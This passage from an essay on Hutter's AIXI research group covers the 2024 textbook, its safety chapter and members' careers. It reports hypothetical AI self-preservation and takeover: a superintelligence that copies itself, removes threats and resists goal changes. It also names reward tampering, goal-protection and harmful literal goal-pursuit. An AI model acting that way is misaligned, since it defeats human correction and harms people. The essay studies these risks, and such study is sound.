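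Hutter and colleagues divide its 516 pages into six parts and 16 chapters. The table compares them with the lecture titles from 2017.

| Subject | Lectures in 2017 | Chapters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical background | Weeks 2–3 | 2 |
| Prediction | Weeks 3, 4 and 6 | 3–5 |
| AIXI and its optimality | Weeks 7–8 | 6–8 |
| Other universal agents | No separate lecture | 9 |
| Several agents together | No separate lecture | 10 |
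| Approximations | Weeks 7 and 9, and the project | 11–13 |
| Feature reinforcement learning | No separate lecture | 14 |
| Safety | No separate lecture | 15 |
| Philosophy | Week 12 | 16 |

Most of the subjects without a lecture of their own are ones that the group's students and collaborators had developed since 2009.

### What a reader can do after each part

Hutter and colleagues wrote the book for students near the end of an undergraduate degree. A long background chapter in the first part covers the mathematics, probability, information theory and computability needed for the rest. Students who have read it should be able to follow the definitions, but they still need to be comfortable with mathematics to follow the proofs.

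The second part teaches prediction. The draft of the book's introduction, which Catt adapted for the thesis, begins with the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. These are the first digits of π, but also of the fraction 355/113. The next digit is 2 in both, and the one after that is 6 in π and 9 in the fraction. Until that digit appears, the only reason to prefer one over the other is that it is simpler.

The book then covers Solomonoff's guarantee that his predictor's total expected squared error, over an infinite sequence of bits, is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. If that description is 100 bits long, the predicted probability is wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,500 steps on average. The predictor isn't computable, so the next two chapters cover context tree weighting and its variations, which readers can program. One variation can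 switch between models partway through a sequence, which helps, for example, when a file contains text followed by an image.

The third part is about agents, and a reader who finishes it can define AIXI, explain the different senses in which an agent can be optimal, and say which agents are optimal in each sense. The fourth part is closest to the old group project. It starts with AIXI-MDP, an agent that assumes the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, then covers the Monte Carlo program. Hutter and colleagues supply pseudocode, experimental results for comparison, and links to implementations in Java and C, so a reader working alone can do roughly what the students did in 2017.

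The fifth part has only one chapter, on feature reinforcement learning and its compressed histories, the subject of three of the seven Canberra doctorates. The chapter presents a second way to build an agent. The last part covers safety and philosophy and involves more argument than calculation.

### The chapters from former members' research

The chapters on optimality and on other universal agents depend heavily on work by Lattimore, Orseau and Leike. Catt's overview credits Lattimore and Hutter with the first limits on asymptotic optimality, Orseau with the proof that AIXI can fail, and Lattimore with the exploring agent BayesExp. It also recommends Leike's thesis as an excellent summary of the theory. The chapter on several agents covers the grain of truth problem, which Leike helped solve.

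The overview is also least reliable here. It states that AIXI will eventually act as well as the best possible agent in every environment it considers. Orseau disproved this in 2010, and the overview cites the disproof a little later. It also warns that knowledge-seeking agents would watch random noise forever, then cites a later version of these agents that is robust to noise.

The printed 2024 book seems more careful. One of Hutter's later co-authors finds it less optimistic about convergence than the 2005 book, because it incorporates Leike's results on bad priors in many places. But its abstract still describes AIXI as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments" and doesn't mention the exceptions, so a beginner who reads only the abstract would come away believing something the group itself had refuted.

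### What the book teaches about safety

In the draft introduction, the authors treat advanced AI as a different kind of danger from nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. A bomb left alone won't go off, and neither a bomb nor a virus makes plans to get around the precautions against it. They also compare AI with asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, all of which people used for decades before they understood and reduced the harm. The authors think a superintelligent system would not allow such a slow correction, because it would copy itself, remove threats to its goal and resist attempts to change that goal.

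Their main difficulty is choosing the goal. An agent told to maximize happiness might forcibly stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains and keep them alive as long as possible. One told to remove all suffering could exterminate every creature that can suffer. The authors blame a lack of common sense, which is probably the wrong diagnosis. AIXI would eventually predict people's objections very well, and today's language models can easily explain what is wrong with both plans. The argument holds even if the agent understands the objections, as long as it has no reason to act on them.

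They propose using AIXI to model how a very capable system would behave, then looking for ways to solve or avoid the problems that appear. They don't conclude that safe AI is hopeless. They recommend starting further reading with Everitt's thesis, and also cite the paper by Martin and colleagues on death.

This approach is useful for problems that follow from maximizing reward, such as tampering with the reward signal, but less so for problems that come from how developers train a system. The draft is also too confident in places, such as in its claim that an unaligned superintelligence "will quickly establish itself as the dominant force in the world". The theory can't show whether a physical system would gain power, or how quickly.

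The authors take fewer positions in the philosophical part. They ask whether people would owe rights to an intelligent machine, and whether making it work for them would amount to servitude. They give arguments on several sides and don't claim to have the answers. They end the printed book by asking whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what would follow.

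### How it differs from the 2005 book

Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* has eight chapters, most of which end with open problems. He wrote it partly to interest AI researchers in algorithmic information theory. One chapter shows how tasks such as strategic games and supervised learning fit into the AIXI framework. The closing discussion covers free will, consciousness and the future of AI, but the book has no chapter on safety. An early reviewer thought that Hutter had settled the matter for mathematicians but not for pragmatists.

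The 2024 textbook gives the pragmatists much more than the 2005 book did. Hutter and colleagues call it a prequel and a sequel, not a second edition, because it explains the basics more gently and then covers twenty years of later work. Some parts are harder than the 2005 book, especially those on context trees and the grain of truth problem. Hutter writes in *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page* that it omits much of the more advanced material from 2005, so a researcher may still need both.

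According to the same page, students should read Russell and Norvig on AI, Sutton and Barto on reinforcement learning, and Li and Vitányi on Kolmogorov complexity before opening the old book. Li and Vitányi's book has its own prerequisites in computability theory. Hutter tells students too impatient for all this that for 50 years others have tried to build superintelligent machines without the background and failed, "and so will you".

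Hutter has since qualified this advice. He now writes that many jobs in general AI need different skills, and that neural networks may be enough to reach it. He still recommends the foundations because they outlast trends. The 2022 draft was more insistent on theory first. It argued that nobody reached the moon by building lots of rockets and hoping one would work, and that the theory should be well developed before anyone builds the first rocket. AI companies have mostly done the opposite, with great success at making systems capable. The comparison applies better to safety, since nobody wants to learn from a disastrous failure.

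### Reviews and readers

Hutter and colleagues print four recommendations under the heading "Critics' Reviews", but the publisher uses them as endorsements, and none identifies a weakness. Two come from people close to Hutter. Legg was his doctoral student, and Schmidhuber led the group Hutter joined in Switzerland. The other two are by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Alan Dix of Swansea University. Yampolskiy calls the book "seminal work", while Dix praises its theoretical depth and sees a use for it in education "at an appropriate level".

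The later co-author who noticed the change of tone on convergence recommends the book as a first introduction to AIXI, finding it much more readable than its predecessor, with fewer dry convergence results. The same reader finds some definitions slightly less detailed and says the book contains little original mathematics, which mostly ties existing results together. Another reader welcomed the book but objected to the theory, arguing that AIXI isn't part of its own world and that reward is the wrong way to think about agents.

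Readers also disagree about which book to read first. *Recommended Media*, an online reading list, suggests reading the 2005 book before the 2024 textbook. That order seems backwards for most people, because the authors wrote the textbook to supply the background missing from the earlier book. Researchers already use the textbook as a reference; *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, cites it for AIXI's prior.

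### A community without a department

The book gave students a way to start learning the subject when Hutter could take on hardly any of them. In July 2025, Hutter announced a website for people interested in AIXI and Solomonoff induction (*AIT&ML Community Hub*, 2025). Cole Wyeth, his co-author on several recent papers, had built most of it. Aram Ebtekar, another AIXI researcher, helped, and the mathematician Boumediene Hamzi did much of the organizing and planned a reading group on the new textbook.

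Wyeth explained the purpose in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*. Hutter wanted researchers to meet regularly between conferences. He also wanted other senior people to advise students, because more applied than he could supervise. More speculatively, the organizers hoped to fund some independent researchers. Someone asked why they didn't use LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, and was told that most of the intended members were not part of that community.

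The website opened two days before a symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning at Imperial College London. Hamzi, Hutter and Kamaludin Dingle organized the symposium to follow a first meeting at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022. That November, Hutter gave two lectures on universal AI at the University of Sydney. The following February, Hamzi (2026), in *3rd Symposium on Machine Learning and Algorithmic Information Theory*, invited contributions to a third meeting. Wyeth and Ebtekar joined the organizers, and the meeting had a new emphasis on safety. According to *Third Symposium on AIT and ML: AI Safety Applications*, the earlier meetings had mostly attracted academics, and the organizers now wanted a wider range of safety researchers to come to Oxford from 27 to 29 July 2026.

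The website still lists regular research meetings, and some of the people behind it have also started AIXI Labs, a nonprofit laboratory in London. Its core team is Wyeth as executive director, Hutter as research director and Ebtekar as research scientist. Its fellows in 2026 include two people who were never part of the Canberra group: Yegon Kim, who helped to prove that a universal agent can do without a model of the world, and Damini Kusum, who studied prediction with reflective oracles.

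The three plan to derive risks and remedies from AIXI and then test them on agents built from language models. One critic objects that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face, because developers use reward to signal what they want, while AIXI maximizes the reward itself, whatever its designers meant by it. The founders don't propose to make language models more like AIXI, but they expect agents that keep learning over long periods to approach some version of it as they become more powerful. In 2026 they advertised for a scientist to run the experiments. Applicants needed experience with language-model agents and enough mathematics to learn the theory quickly, but didn't have to know it already.

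## What the members say they took with them

Employment records show that Leike left Oxford for DeepMind, but not why. The sources for the members' reasons are interviews, talks and the opening pages of theses. Leike and Legg have explained themselves at some length, while Hutter mostly argues for the theory itself. One largely has to infer the motives of Everitt, Lattimore and Filan from what they did.

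### Legg's forecast

Legg came to the subject around 2001, when he was a software engineer, by reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would give people ever stronger reasons to look for algorithms that could use them. He expected that in the 2020s someone would train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took this forecast seriously enough to return to university, and he started his doctorate at IDSIA in 2003.

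In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview, Legg told Patel that he had worried about the safety of general AI well before DeepMind existed. A recollection fifteen years after the event would be weak evidence on its own, but his 2008 thesis supports it. In the last chapter, he argued that if people waited until intelligent machines seemed close, it would be too late to think the issues through. He pointed out that people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. He also hoped that his gentle introduction to AIXI would lead more people to use the theory to study safety. He ended a London talk from his postdoctoral years, advertised by The Lecture List, with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

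Legg thinks the theory has held up well, and told Patel that recent progress was "very aligned" with his thesis. AIXI combines an extremely good sequence predictor with search and a reward signal, and he considers today's language models to be such predictors. In his view, having the predictor therefore solves much of the problem, and turning it into a powerful agent is "just sort of another step".

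The thesis partly bears this out. Legg wrote that a breakthrough was perhaps more likely to come from finding an algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequences than from scaling AIXI down, and this is roughly what happened. But he gave more space to brain simulation and artificial evolution, and he said that nobody could tell which approach would succeed.

He is less satisfied with the score he and Hutter invented. He admitted to Patel that the choice of universal machine is unresolved. He would choose one that favours the kinds of environments people live in. In practice, he would call a system generally intelligent once it had passed a broad set of tests of human abilities and once determined critics could no longer find an ordinary mental task it failed.

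Legg's ideas about safety also partly resemble AIXI, although he didn't draw the comparison. He wants a system to predict the consequences of each option with a good model of the world, judge them by ethical principles, and only then act. Patel asked several times how anyone could ensure that the system follows the intended principles and not others it has read about. Legg answered that people must specify the principles and keep checking the system's reasoning. Universal AI has least to offer on this problem, since AIXI plans equally well for good and terrible goals.

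### Leike's turn to experiments

Leike became interested in general AI and its safety around 2012, when he was finishing a master's degree and trying to decide what to do with his career. He had worked on software verification. He then found Hutter's model, AIXI, by reading online, as he recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Nobody knew what general AI would look like, so he wanted to work on something "more timeless", and AIXI attracted him because it was possible to prove things about it.

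He says two successes at DeepMind changed his mind: DQN, the network that learned Atari games from the screen, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning, which combines rewards with large neural networks, was promising. His training was in theory, but there was very little theory for these systems, and what there was suggested that they shouldn't work.

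A standard example shows the problem. Suppose there are two states, neither of which ever gives any reward, so both are worth 0. A learner with a table of values would soon discover this. But suppose it has only one adjustable number, $w$, and estimates the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. The first state leads to the second, and the discount rate is 0.9. If the learner updates only from the first state, it replaces $w$ with

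$$0.9 \times 2w = 1.8\,w .$$

Starting from 1, the estimate reaches about 357 after ten updates, and it keeps growing. A neural network also has to use the same numbers to estimate many states, and its formulas are far more complicated. In practice, engineers can often tune such a system until it works. Leike saw two options, developing the missing theory, as many smart people had long tried to do, or switching to different tools, and he chose to switch.

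He still found AIXI useful for picturing an advanced agent as something that learns a model of the world, plans in it and chooses actions that are good in the long run. But he thought he had made a mistake by getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but don't carry over to real systems. He also doubted that theory done outside the projects that build general AI could make things go well, and thought people working on alignment should be part of those projects and understand the technology in detail.

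Documents from the time suggest a slower change than Leike's 2019 summary does. In December 2015, after DQN had appeared in *Nature*, he gave a talk at Cambridge, *General Reinforcement Learning*, in which he still set practical algorithms aside in favour of fundamental problems. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, eight months after AlphaGo's victory, he classed AlphaGo as narrow AI because it couldn't play chess. He was more impressed by DQN, which reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games, and he wrote that learning many different games fitted Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. So the theory may have helped him see why DQN mattered.

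He then went to the Future of Humanity Institute because he still wanted to do theory. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he stayed about six months and changed his mind. Experiments seemed to him under-explored and easier to approach. This puts the decisive change in late 2016 or early 2017, well after the two events he later gave as its causes. Those events may still have caused it, but he took a while to act on them.

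### Hutter's case for staying

Hutter has never made such a turn. He writes on his home page that he is attracted to fundamental problems between science and philosophy that "have a chance of being solved in my expected lifespan". His biography for a November 2025 talk in Adelaide (AIML 2025) credits his books with the first "sound and complete theory" of superintelligent machines. "Complete" is generous, because although AIXI is completely defined, Hutter helped to prove that its performance depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine.

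The job notice from AIXI Labs, where he is research director, is more persuasive. It divides most AI research into work that is mathematically clean but narrow and work that is practical but too opaque for rigorous safety analysis. The laboratory wants methods that are general enough to describe powerful agents but can still be analyzed with proofs.

Leike's argument for experiments depended on whether we can learn something from present systems about the ones people will build later. If future agents are very different, a theorem about all capable agents might be more useful than a hundred experiments on today's. So far events have supported Leike's view. His methods for learning from human judgments carried over from simulated robots to language models, and researchers can now observe misbehaviour in deployed systems that people had previously only predicted through argument. Hutter's side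 has also moved towards his view, since AIXI Labs plans experiments of its own.

Elliot Catt was the most optimistic of the later students. In 2022 he argued that universal AI is a "viable and realistic approach" to general AI, and that people would eventually reach it by improving approximations of AIXI. His work already relied on language models. In one chapter, the agent sends a string of bits, and a language model's predictions determine which action the bits stand for, so that likely actions need fewer bits. An agent could then play chess or write a program through the same simple interface. The method uses compression theory, but the language model supplies most of the knowledge.

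Hutter's students most consistently praise his supervision. In 2008, Legg was grateful that Hutter always went through his work carefully, which he noted not every supervisor does. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike thanked Hutter for countless hours spent on drafts and for forcing him to be absolutely rigorous. The two students praised the same habit eight years apart, which suggests more than the usual politeness of acknowledgements. Leike later advised applicants to choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one.

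### Everitt, Lattimore and Filan

Everitt was interested in the theory before he arrived in Canberra. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists his 2013 master's thesis in Stockholm, *Universal Induction and Optimization: No Free Lunch?*, but not when he began to worry about AI, so he may have come to Hutter for the theory and taken up safety later. By 2018 he was working on both. In a survey that year, he and his colleagues wrote that general AI would be a major event with serious safety concerns, and that they wanted to make the scattered literature easy to find.

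Nothing in Lattimore's work on bandits suggests that concern about AI risk guided his career. Almost all of Filan's later work is about safety, and he was already interested in the subject in Canberra, where he was one of the students who pointed Leike to the main online forum on it.

### LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

That forum was LessWrong, the centre of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason more carefully. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike thanks Filan, Emily Cutts Worthington, Mayank Daswani and Buck Shlegeris for encouraging him to read more of it, along with Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the same readers. He also thanks MIRI for enabling his workshops in its MIRIx series. He had been interested in safety since about 2012, so his fellow students probably strengthened that interest rather than created it.

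The connection is older than the Canberra doctorates. In 2008 Legg called the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then named, perhaps the premier organization for the safe development of powerful AI. He noted that one of Hutter's papers was among the institute's core readings, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was studying whether AIXI could help with safety. He also noted that the institute's main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had not yet published in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. AIXI was a precise model of the kind of machine the institute worried about, and Hutter's students found people there who took such machines seriously.

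The contact led to at least one substantial result, the solution to the grain of truth problem by Leike and two MIRI researchers. But by 2019 Leike had become critical of parts of the safety community. He told the Future of Life Institute that people wrote too many vague blog posts, which are hard to criticize or build on, and sometimes reinvented existing ideas because they didn't read enough of the machine learning literature. He wanted them to publish technical papers at the main conferences. Hutter had trained him to be rigorous, which may explain this view, but by then Leike also had to persuade machine learning researchers at work.

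### Why so many went to DeepMind

Legg's position there must have helped. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that he spent much of his time hiring when the company had about 400 employees, and he recruited Hutter himself in 2019. He told TIME that he used to talk to applicants about how soon general AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they reacted. A student who had spent years on a mathematical model of superintelligence was unlikely to be shocked by such talk. Legg didn't decide alone, though, as all three founders interviewed Leike, who described this as unusual.

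Shared concern about AI risk seems to predict what members worked on better than where they worked. It fits Leike's move to DeepMind, and probably Everitt's. But Lattimore went there to work on bandits, and Hutter and Catt mostly studied prediction after joining, while Filan and Shlegeris, who did work on safety, went to Berkeley.

Academic jobs in this field were scarce. Legg thanked his Swiss funders because many agencies won't support such speculative research, and Hutter postponed his scholarships and postdoc position in 2018. However, neither Legg nor Leike gives the shortage as a reason for moving. Legg was a postdoc in London when he helped to found DeepMind, and Leike left a postdoc at Oxford because he had changed his mind about theory. Both posts were temporary, so the lack of permanent ones may still have mattered.

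The best-supported explanation is demand. In 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team wanted more people with machine learning doctorates but couldn't find enough who were also excited about safety. Hiring had been harder before that. Legg told Patel that his first safety hire, around 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. None of the Canberra doctoral graduates had arrived by then. A few years later, the team needed reinforcement learning graduates who took general AI seriously, and Legg knew a place that trained them. For those who didn't work on safety, the ordinary competition for reinforcement learning researchers is enough of an explanation. Leike said people were eager to offer a lot of money to anyone with a machine learning doctorate.

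Interviews are good evidence of the reasons people gave and, together with dated documents, of the order of events, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Leike cared about AI safety before he knew of AIXI, so he might have reached DeepMind from another university. He also had a practical reason to make experimental work sound promising in 2019, because he was inviting listeners to apply to his team. Interviewers also seek out people who became prominent, so hosts of AI podcasts rarely talk to people like Nguyen, Daswani and Majeed, who could say whether the theory was useful outside the large laboratories.

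### Outside judgments

Some outsiders think safety needs more mathematics of this kind. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* presents one of them, an independent researcher funded by MIRI who develops mathematical theories of safe AI and defends this approach against the laboratories' reliance on experiments. The introduction uses the example of whether any agent that has goals will seek power by default. Without precise definitions, such disputes become a clash of intuitions. The Canberra group's work on self-modification supports this point by showing that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how its designers define value. But Kosoy is defending theory in general, not Hutter's version of it.

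According to TIME, Yoshua Bengio dismissed forecasts like Legg's until 2023. A year later he and Stuart Russell joined Cohen and Hutter in writing the paper on penalties for straying from human behaviour. Both are leading researchers from outside the group, and they evidently found the theory useful for at least one problem with language models. Critics still doubt that a theory of reward maximizers fits the way developers train their systems.

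None of these people were judging the training itself. Leike's hiring advice comes closer to doing so, although he was not an outsider. He told Wiblin and Harris that theoretical safety research requires someone to be "really, really good at math". For experimental work, he thought applicants should understand linear algebra and statistics but usually didn't need to be good at proving theorems.
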